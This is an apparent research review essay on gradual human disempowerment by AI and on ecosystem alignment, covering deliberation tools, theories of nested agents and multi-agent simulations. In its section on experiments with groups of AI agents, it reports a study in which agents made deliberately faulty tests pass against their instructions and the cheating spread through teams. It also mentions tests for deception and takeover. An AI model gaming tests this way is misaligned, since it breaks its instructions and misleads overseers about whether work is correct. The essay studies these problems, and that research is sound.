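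Agencies can fight fake comments by checking identities, but they can't reject comments from real people who follow the rules, even if AI has made commenting take almost no effort. Suppose a planning office usually gets 300 objections to a project and spends 20 minutes on each, for a total of 100 hours. If AI agents help 6,000 residents object, the office needs 2,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. The office may then be less able to consider any of the objections properly, even though the residents were all entitled to object.

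AI could help the office by sorting the 6,000 letters into, say, 40 distinct arguments for officials to answer, but the sorting might lose the most valuable arguments. Officials could check it by reading a random sample of 300 letters, but if only three residents mention an old well beneath the site, they would have about a 14% chance of seeing any of those three letters. A better check would be to tell all residents which argument the system filed their letter under and let them object if it was wrong. Residents with AI agents might then automate their objections too, so the office would need to limit objections to errors in sorting.

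A second remedy is to rely less on open comments. A citizens' assembly of 100 randomly chosen people gives officials a measure of public opinion that nobody can change by sending more AI-written letters, because the number of members stays the same. An assembly can't replace the right to object, because a random group may not include anyone who knows about the well.

### Deciding or being consulted

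The same tool can give people more power in one setting and only a chance to express their views in another. If the bank's lending committee uses an AI facilitator, its members may share more of what they know, and their vote still sets the policy. If the bank uses the Habermas Machine to collect its customers' views, the committee can ignore the customers' statement, however good it is. Officials are likewise free to ignore opinion maps unless they commit beforehand to act on the results, or at least to respond to them publicly.

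The case that AI can strengthen human decisions is currently strongest for facilitators and forecasting tools, provided that members can add their own options and sometimes work without the AI to see whether their choices change. AI mediators rank second because members approve the wording but the AI drafts it. AI delegates could also help as advisers, but those that vote on their own give people less say than ordinary consultation does, because the opinions on record may not be their own.

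Ireland offers a model for linking public consultation to a binding vote. Its Citizens' Assembly, which began work in 2016, recommended legalising abortion after hearing from experts and the public. Parliament then called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. An AI mediator could have helped the assembly draft its recommendation faster, and voters could still have rejected it.

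## Can a whole society of people and AI systems be aligned?

A citizens' assembly can settle one question well while the economy and the state drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to maintain human values and agency in large systems that contain both people and machines. This research would have to consider, for example, a bank, its customers, its regulator and all their AI systems together, because traditional institutional design assumes that everyone in the institution is human.

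The term describes a problem more than a method. Kulveit and colleagues say it is unclear what it means for a large, complex system to serve people who are used to thinking on a smaller scale. A borrower can say whether a loan was useful, but few people could say whether their country's whole credit system serves them.

### Institutions shape the people they serve

Douglas describes two simple views that each miss half of the task. Someone who looks only at the whole may say that people can't lose control of civilisation because they are the civilisation. Someone who looks only at individuals will want to give them more votes and rights. But institutions influence what people want and vote for. If banks advertise holiday loans for twenty years, many customers will come to want one, and a survey will find that the banks are serving their customers well.

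This influence is not always harmful. Healthy democracies have constitutions and law enforcement, but also citizens who want them. Douglas admits that aligning people to their civilisation sounds like totalitarian brainwashing, and proposes aiming for a "friendly Leviathan" that is neither too strong nor absent. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) Douglas offers no test for telling civic education from manipulation, which any theory of ecosystem alignment would need.

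Douglas would like such a theory to explain why the US Constitution does not lead to centralised power. James Madison argued in 1788 that officials in each branch have the means and the ambition to resist the others, but that can't be the whole explanation. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt proposed adding up to six justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down several of his laws. Although his party held about three-quarters of the Senate, senators voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee. Many senators and voters apparently valued an independent court, and living under the Constitution had probably helped teach them to. Argentina modelled much of its 1853 constitution on the American one but later had a series of military coups.

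A good theory would explain which attitudes a constitution depends on and how the constitution keeps producing them. It would also account for the large growth in presidential power since Madison's time, which makes Douglas's example less clear-cut than it sounds.

### Agents made of smaller agents

Such a theory has to treat both a government and its officials as agents. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* calls the larger agent a superagent and its members subagents. A group counts as a superagent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict its behaviour. A bank usually qualifies, but a crowd in a shopping centre does not.

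Kulveit wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that it applies equally to a department in a bank and a bank in an economy. Voting models don't do this, because they combine agents into a decision or contract, which is not an agent. The theory must also represent intentions, including goals that one level has for another, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees. Finally, it must describe real conflicts, including cases where a superagent gains agency and its members lose it. Gradual disempowerment would be such a case on a very large scale.

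Kulveit compares current knowledge to the study of strategy before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all understood parts of the subject but had no common mathematics. One candidate for a common mathematics here is active inference, which represents everything an agent does in terms of beliefs and lets higher and lower levels predict and influence each other. Kulveit hopes a finished theory could even define when a superagent is kind to its subagents.

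A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggests a toy model in which a group's decision shows an intention of its own if some set of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two departments of a bank each toss a coin to decide between two options. Either department could have a good reason to do this, for example if it thinks the other will anticipate and exploit any fixed choice. But the pair as a whole can't, because the tosses produce four equally likely combinations, and choosing the best one outright would do at least as well as the average of the four. The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic, and it doesn't cover the harder half of Douglas's problem, in which the group changes what its members want.

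One reader objected that mathematics in economics and psychology usually explains parts of a system, and that understanding the whole requires several different tools. Kulveit replied that a specification of how values should change will need to be exact to hold up as AI becomes more intelligent. Douglas guesses that people may have to wait until aligned early versions of human-level AI can work out the theory for them. In that case, ecosystem alignment would depend on first achieving single-system alignment, and people would be delegating to AI the question of how to keep their influence.

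### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a more practical problem: what institutions know about the people they serve. It aims to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. In its main example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" at a social media company and quarterly revenue in the market. A bank customer may likewise want to live near a sick parent, but the bank's software records a mortgage application and its board sees loan volume.

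Edelman and colleagues criticize the two usual ways of representing values. A ranking of preferences doesn't record reasons, so it can't distinguish someone who puts career before family out of ambition from someone who does so under social pressure. Written principles are too vague. An AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, or refuse so that the student learns. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which give values a structure that includes their justifications and their connections to each other. They compare this structure to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say.

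Their most concrete example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from earlier research. An AI interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would focus on when choosing an answer. Some people who began by wanting ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion ended up caring about whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. These judgments link the values in a graph, and an algorithm uses the graph to select the values that participants collectively consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't selected.

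Institutions could use such values in their contracts. Edelman and colleagues suggest AI intermediaries that bargain for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they help those consumers live as they want to. For example, borrowers might pay a bank less interest upfront, then a bonus later if the loan served the purpose they had named. AI representatives could also use a graph of citizens' values to negotiate regulation with companies' AI systems faster than a legislature could.

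The approach has several weaknesses. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to separate what users want from what the AI suggested, and a values interview is such a conversation. The grammar is also less neutral than it sounds, since one version excludes aims that are only means to an end, such as acquiring wealth, and someone who grew up poor might reasonably object. AI representatives that act before citizens can respond would take over more decisions, and the paper leaves open how they could remain democratically legitimate.

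The most serious difficulty is that a bank can understand its customers' values perfectly and still ignore them. The intermediaries would give the bank a reason to act on those values, but they get their bargaining power from customers' money, which customers could lose through gradual disempowerment. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical".

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

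Douglas also proposes simulating whole civilisations, since researchers can now run hundreds of AI agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that groups behave differently from their members. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to tailor code to the tests. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

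When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
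|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and Vaid had planted one cheater, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. In small teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

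Some of the results are less alarming. A third of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, but mainly because they had read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated about as often when they read that sentence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

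Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task. Even so, a developer who tested Luna on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team. The agents were breaking their instructions, but gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI breaking its instructions.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) comes closer to that with a traffic experiment. Fifty AI agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and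 the average rose to 95 minutes.

With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Hardly any switched, and all ten simulated populations were still stuck in this pattern after 100 rounds. Each agent tried to predict what the others would do, but they made the same prediction because they all ran on the same model. Claude and Gemini models reacted to the warning in the same direction but didn't get stuck. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck at its default setting even without the warning.

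### A formula for group opinion

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, can predict when a group will get stuck. Their agents see which of two opinions every other agent holds and then choose one. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing opinion A closely followed

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

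Here m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is the strength of its tendency to conform. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. If 90% of the group already holds B, it chooses A only 8% of the time, so the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. With β = 2, the group can remain stuck on B only if h is below about 0.27.

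De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary by starting groups on the side their model disfavoured, and the boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned. Temporary pressure could have lasting effects. In one case, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after the 35 left. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* studies a simple coordination game. Its 2025 abstract likewise reports that interaction can override a model's preferences, and that large groups settle into predictable outcomes.

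De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" narrowly, for a group that goes against its model's own leaning, even on questions like cats or dogs. That leaning may have little to do with human values. The agents in their study also had no memory and exchanged no arguments, so the formula may not describe agents that deliberate.

### Can simulated agents stand in for people?

Simulations can test AI agents directly, but they are much weaker evidence about people. When 240 people played the traffic game in groups of 20, their trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. The people varied far more than the AI agents did. Some consistently followed the daily information and others consistently avoided the road it favoured, which may have kept the roads balanced.

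A simulation may reproduce a group's overall behaviour without reproducing how individuals behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared AI agents with people who had played a repeated cooperation game. The agents reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stabilisation, but not the range of individual behaviour or the way people responded to their neighbours. A policy tested on such agents could therefore fail with real people. Asking the agents what people value would be even riskier, because AI "digital twins" predict individuals' answers poorly.

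Experiments that mix real people with AI agents avoid part of this problem. Ezaki and colleagues found that in groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. If the agents had been driving for clients, people who delegated to them would have had longer trips than people who chose their own road.

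Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how mixed groups of 24 develop a common way to describe an abstract shape. Over 40 rounds, random pairs saw each other's descriptions and could adjust their own. With three AI agents, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group, and the agents tended to move towards the people's descriptions. When a third or half of the members were AI, agreement fell. With 18 agents and six people, agreement was strong again, but the group described the shape in terms of triangles and squares, while the group with three agents had described it as a sitting rabbit. The people in the group with 18 agents adopted the final description but agreed with it less.

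This is a small example of Douglas's two-way problem, since the group changed how its members spoke without persuading them. But Chen and colleagues ran only one group of 24 at each of these proportions, so the differences may partly reflect chance, and all the agents came from one model family. Describing a shape also doesn't settle what a society should value.

### What could be tested now

De Marzo and colleagues' formula for populations of AI agents makes numerical predictions that experiments could have refuted, and Vaid, who also studied such populations, recorded predictions before each experiment. Ecosystem alignment and the theory of nested agents do not yet make such predictions, so no observation could count against them.

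Full-stack alignment could be tested fairly soon. A bank could give some randomly chosen branches a graph of their customers' values and give the rest ordinary satisfaction scores. Two years later, it could ask borrowers whether their loans had served the purposes they named at the start. Human interviewers should collect the answers, so that the AI that helped form the values doesn't also judge the result.

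To study nested agents, researchers could build a small government in which two offices can veto each other. They could staff both with the same AI model, with different models, or with people, and count how often one office gains power at the other's expense. If Madison is right, the vetoes should work whoever holds the offices, as long as each officeholder is ambitious. The traffic experiment suggests two copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time, and then neither would stop the other. A useful theory of nested agents would predict the results in advance.

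## Why is there so little of this research?

The best public estimates of how many people work on each area of AI safety come from the research firm Arb. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts a year of papers and online posts into research agendas. It estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time researchers work on iterative alignment, which adjusts a model's behaviour by training it on judgments of its output. The estimate is 5 to 15 for *Aligned to who?*, the category that includes "Gradual Disempowerment". That category covers any technical work on bringing the variety of human values and communities into AI development. One of its nine listed papers, for example, is about making chatbots politically neutral, so only some of these researchers study the cumulative loss of human influence.

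The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives another estimate in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*: about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens work on many other risks.

These figures are rough. Arb's researchers spent about two hours on each category and used only public information. They left out policy work and research on society's resilience, which may employ some of the people missing from the count. One group complained that the review had listed its work under titles that appeared to be invented. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the 500 include staff at AI companies who would need to make their products follow instructions even if nobody worried about catastrophe.

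The companies' research priorities show a similar gap. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* recommends research on measuring AI systems' abilities and alignment, understanding how they reason, monitoring them, and making them resistant to attack. It includes permanent loss of human control among the catastrophes to prevent, but none of its headings concerns control that people give away in small steps. The list appeared in January 2025, the same month as "Gradual Disempowerment", and Anthropic presents it as a selection, so the omission doesn't show that the company rejected the topic. Google DeepMind's researchers did consider it later that year. They listed "structural risks" with misuse, misalignment and mistakes as four kinds of severe harm from AI, but chose to concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

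Funding is harder to count. In October 2024, what is now Britain's AI Security Institute opened a grant programme for "systemic" AI safety, with £4 million for about 20 projects in the first round, but the programme also covered many other problems, such as deepfakes. The institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. Kulveit's research group, Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other, but Kulveit said in 2025 that it had cut this work to almost nothing for lack of money. 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment suggests four organisations where people might do relevant research: ACS, Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and the funder Coefficient Giving. The list omits RAND, where Moon and Boudreaux work.

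*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) had already called for such work. It argued that an AI system trained to satisfy people's intentions may change those intentions, because that can be the easier way to satisfy them. The paper called on developers to make preserving human agency a separate goal, and proposed a field called "agency foundations" to work out how. The field's four starting topics were game theory for well-meaning AI, formal versions of human rights, the way neural networks represent agency, and AI that learns from people's internal states.

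Mitelut and colleagues also simulated people taking advice from a truthful AI system that never coerced them. The AI could drastically change the simulated people's goals even when its influence on their values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Arb's review, two years later, has no heading for agency foundations, though it has one for "agent foundations", the mathematics of what an agent is.

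### Why researchers work on other problems

Researchers have not agreed on what success against gradual disempowerment would look like, which makes progress hard to demonstrate and publish. Arb acknowledges that its review mostly captures problems on which someone can already write a paper. But vague goals have not kept people away from other topics. Anthropic says many questions about a model's alignment are "vague or ill-defined" and recommends studying them anyway. The lack of an agreed measure of success probably slows this research more than it stops people from starting it.

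Experiments are also harder to set up. A student can download an AI model and test it the same afternoon, but can't do that with an economy. The bargaining experiments at ACS needed a lot of engineering and computing power. This obstacle is shrinking, as Vaid's experiments with some 20,000 agents show, and much of the work needs no experiment at all. A list of research projects that Douglas published in 2025 included many on which a motivated undergraduate might make useful progress in 10 to 20 hours. Douglas promised to comment on the first ten one-page proposals, and according to a later note, seven had arrived. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that interested people are scarce, not just feasible projects.

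The topic also crosses academic boundaries. 80,000 Hours recommends backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science in addition to machine learning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 24 AI risks that puts loss of human agency under human-computer interaction, but unemployment and concentrated power under socioeconomic harm. Research on how the loss of jobs leads to the loss of political influence would fall under both categories. Researchers on the neighbouring problem of concentrated power disagree about whether to worry more about people who seize power deliberately or about dynamics that nobody intends, according to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. Still, climate research draws on just as many disciplines, so this better explains why the work is scattered than why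 there is little of it.

Commercial incentives are a stronger explanation. Most of the AI industry pays for iterative alignment, because customers won't buy a model that ignores instructions. A company gains much less from learning that its customers delegate too much. Saeri and colleagues argue more generally that a developer bears the cost of caution while society gets most of the benefit. The experts they surveyed also disagreed about who should address the loss of human agency. One assigned primary responsibility to developers, who decide how much autonomy a system leaves to people, while another assigned it to users.

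AI companies pay for some of this research. Sharma and colleagues studied disempowering conversations with Anthropic's own chatbot. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, called the subject "under-invested in" in the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents* and suggested measuring how people's skills decay when they use AI. Tamkin and Shen have since tested how an AI assistant affects programmers' learning. These studies all concern how one product affects its users, which a company can observe and improve. No company has the same reason, or the data, to study the combined effects of all AI products.

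Some remedies need nearly everyone to adopt them, which may discourage people from developing them. Kulveit considers the need for such wide adoption the main problem with banning or pausing some kinds of AI, because rivals need a reason to agree. Yet cutting carbon emissions also requires worldwide cooperation, and according to 80,000 Hours, climate change attracts more than ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics. Many of the technical proposals also don't need universal adoption. For example, a single bank can plant errors for its reviewers to find or test its loan officers without AI.

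The history of the field probably matters more. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which drew many people into AI safety, discusses at length a machine that quickly outgrows human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, still contrast their concern with the "abrupt takeover scenarios" common in AI safety. The tests in Arb's review also reflect concern about takeover, as they check for AI systems that deceive people, hide their abilities or copy themselves.

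However, the field has had the idea of a gradual loss since at least 2019, when "What failure looks like", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, described a world that slowly goes wrong as AI pursues measurable targets instead of what people want. Researchers had six years to take up that idea before "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared. Some may have kept focusing on AI takeover out of habit, but others had considered the alternatives and thought takeover was more important.

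### The case that aligned AI makes the research unnecessary

Ryan Greenblatt, who works mainly on misaligned AI, has argued that single-system alignment would solve most of the problem. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he imagines that everyone has an AI representative that is loyal to them and as capable as anyone else's. It could invest their savings and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. It would also point out when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards.

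The argument relies on what AI researchers call strategy stealing. If a rival finds a better way to use money or influence, a person with equally good AI can copy it and so keep roughly their original share of both. For example, a small saver whose AI invests as well as a billionaire's earns the same percentage return.

This protects only what people already have. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and owns $10,000 of shares that return 5%, or $500 a year. If AI eliminates the clerk's job, even the best possible adviser, able to copy every investor in the world, may leave the clerk with only that $500. If returns rise tenfold, the clerk still gets only $5,000. Greenblatt therefore wants people to have representatives early, while they still have wages and votes to bargain with.

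Greenblatt proposes two other measures to help bring this about. The first would require AI companies to let outsiders customise their models by retraining them, rather than just giving them instructions. Other firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user, while a separate safeguard blocked uses such as making biological weapons. The second would raise public awareness through transparency, demonstrations of what AI can do, and more frequent model releases. Frequent releases would also narrow the gap between the public's AI and the systems companies keep for themselves.

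Greenblatt would give low priority to theories of how to align a whole civilisation, because loyal AI advisers could study that question when people needed an answer. Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half and describes it as quick guesses.

Kulveit replied that AI representatives would help somewhat but not solve the problem, because companies and states would have them too. People currently do a company's thinking, so someone who sues a large company can sometimes outsmart its lawyers. Once AI does the thinking, whichever side spends more on computing power can be the cleverer one. A company's many AI systems could also share information and follow one plan, while the representatives of a million citizens would have different aims. Kulveit concludes that people also need institutions, something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

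In Anthropic's test market, people with weaker agents got worse deals, which gives some support to Kulveit's argument. But Kulveit acknowledges that nobody has a theory of how differences in intelligence affect what each side can get.

One of Kulveit's co-authors is less certain, and thinks the answer depends on whether cooperation problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If several small countries in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty that human diplomats had missed. They might also invent new kinds of threats, or refuse to share power because they foresaw that their own side would eventually lose out. Researchers could start to answer this by having AI systems of different abilities negotiate, the kind of experiment ACS had to cut back.

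Timing is another difficulty. A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that before AI is good enough to replace most workers, the people with the best lawyers and the most spare time will benefit most from it. By the time AI is good enough to remove that advantage, many people may already have lost their bargaining power. The same reader asked who would pay for everyone's AI representative and why governments would leave it loyal to its user. Another reader answered that powerful groups compete with each other, so some would gain from defending the arrangement. That is plausible in countries with strong opposition parties and courts, but less so elsewhere.

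### Is it better to wait?

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further than Greenblatt and questions whether gradual disempowerment is a distinct risk. It argues that AI would not have to own anything, so the income from automated businesses would go to their human owners. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. A few dozen people would control the leading AI companies and countries, and with truthful AI advisers they could foresee a disaster and agree to prevent it. The post therefore considers the disempowerment of all humans by aligned AI about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

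This is a good argument against the most extreme outcome, and "Gradual Disempowerment" never explains in detail how heads of state and company directors would lose control of aligned AI. But the post accepts that most people could lose their influence to a small elite without anyone planning it. A former loan officer would gain little from knowing that some humans were still in charge. The argument supports calling the problem power concentration, but it doesn't justify neglecting it.

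The post also argues that work on gradual disempowerment can wait. A takeover or a coup may leave no time to respond, whereas people would have time to study gradual disempowerment as it happened, with help from much better AI. Takeover research is also short of people, and some supporters of research on gradual disempowerment agree that it is.

Climate change is the obvious counterexample, since decades of warnings from scientists have not led to large enough cuts in emissions. But it can also be an argument for waiting, because if whole societies struggle to act on a danger they can see, a few dozen researchers are unlikely to prevent one that most people can't see yet.

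Theoretical work may be able to wait, since future AI may well develop a better theory of institutions than anyone could today. But data has to be collected at the time, because no later technology can recover what nobody recorded. A bank that wants to know in 2030 how well its officers judged loans in 2026 has to test them in 2026. Records of who made which decisions also have to be kept as the decisions are made.

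Even if takeover is more urgent, that also doesn't settle how many people should work on each problem. Suppose takeover and deliberate power grabs are ten times as important as gradual disempowerment, and that 1,000 people work on them while ten work on gradual disempowerment. One more person would increase the larger field's staff by 0.1% or the smaller field's by 10%. If equal percentage increases in staff reduce risk by equal percentages, that person would do ten times as much good in the smaller field. This advantage would last until the smaller field had about 100 people.

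The calculation assumes that progress is equally easy in both fields. Defenders of the present balance would dispute this, and would need to show that progress on gradual disempowerment is at least ten times harder. 80,000 Hours lists a lack of good solutions among the reasons someone might not prioritise the problem, but still thinks more people should work on it.

### What 272 experts said

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. After each round, the experts saw the group's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The study defines loss of human agency and autonomy as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, which may cause people to feel disempowered or lose mental abilities.

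The experts did not rank this risk among the five most severe over the next five years, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They still gave every risk on the list at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

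One expert estimated a 10% chance that loss of agency would lead to catastrophe without new precautions and a 5% chance with them, arguing that cheap measures would seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another predicted that the risk would be "highly neglected" even though the best chance to avoid the worst outcomes might come within five years.

The ranking is weak evidence that the scarcity is justified. A five-year horizon gives more weight to sudden dangers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. If people grew richer while losing influence over the economy, there might be no deaths or financial losses. The experts rated concentration of power separately, and gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe without new precautions and 11% with them. Saeri and colleagues cite "Gradual Disempowerment" to help explain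 why that risk is so persistent. If some of that risk is gradual disempowerment, the experts were more worried about the problem than its own rating suggests.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards in AI models cannot resolve these structural problems, which they assign to competition policy, labour protections and governance. This does not justify a shortage of technical researchers, because regulators still lack tools they need. A regulator who wants to limit how much banks delegate to AI has to measure it first, and developing the agent identifiers and activity records to do so is technical work.

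### Scarce, or done under other names?

Many people seem to consider this their subject. In the same study, 127 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in loss of human agency, slightly more than the 125 who claimed it in AI that pursues its own goals. The experts chose their own labels, and someone who studies how drivers rely on autopilot could reasonably have chosen loss of human agency.

Counting only the category with 5 to 15 researchers misses relevant work elsewhere in Arb's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. For example, "Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment" proposes that AI systems actively help people understand them. The review lists this paper in a section on using knowledge of a model's internal workings to solve practical safety problems, an area with an estimated 30 to 60 researchers.

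Much more of the relevant research lies outside AI safety. Economists have studied for decades how automation affects wages and the share of income that goes to workers. Psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction have studied automation bias since long before chatbots, and Tamkin points to their research on how many machines one person can supervise. Political scientists supplied the voting-power indices and the study of oil states. Together, these researchers number in the thousands.

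Few researchers study how the losses add up. Douglas complains that existing models tend to assume property rights and similar foundations will hold, although gradual disempowerment might weaken them. Research on automation bias usually concerns one person and one machine, and the classic work on voting power assumes that the voters are human. At the hypothetical bank, an economist could count the jobs that disappeared, a psychologist could test whether the remaining loan officers still read the files, and a political scientist could examine who controls the lending committee. Each could do excellent work without noticing that the bank had stopped training loan officers because it needed fewer of them, and that the committee had started to rely on the software because nobody at the bank still understood the loans.
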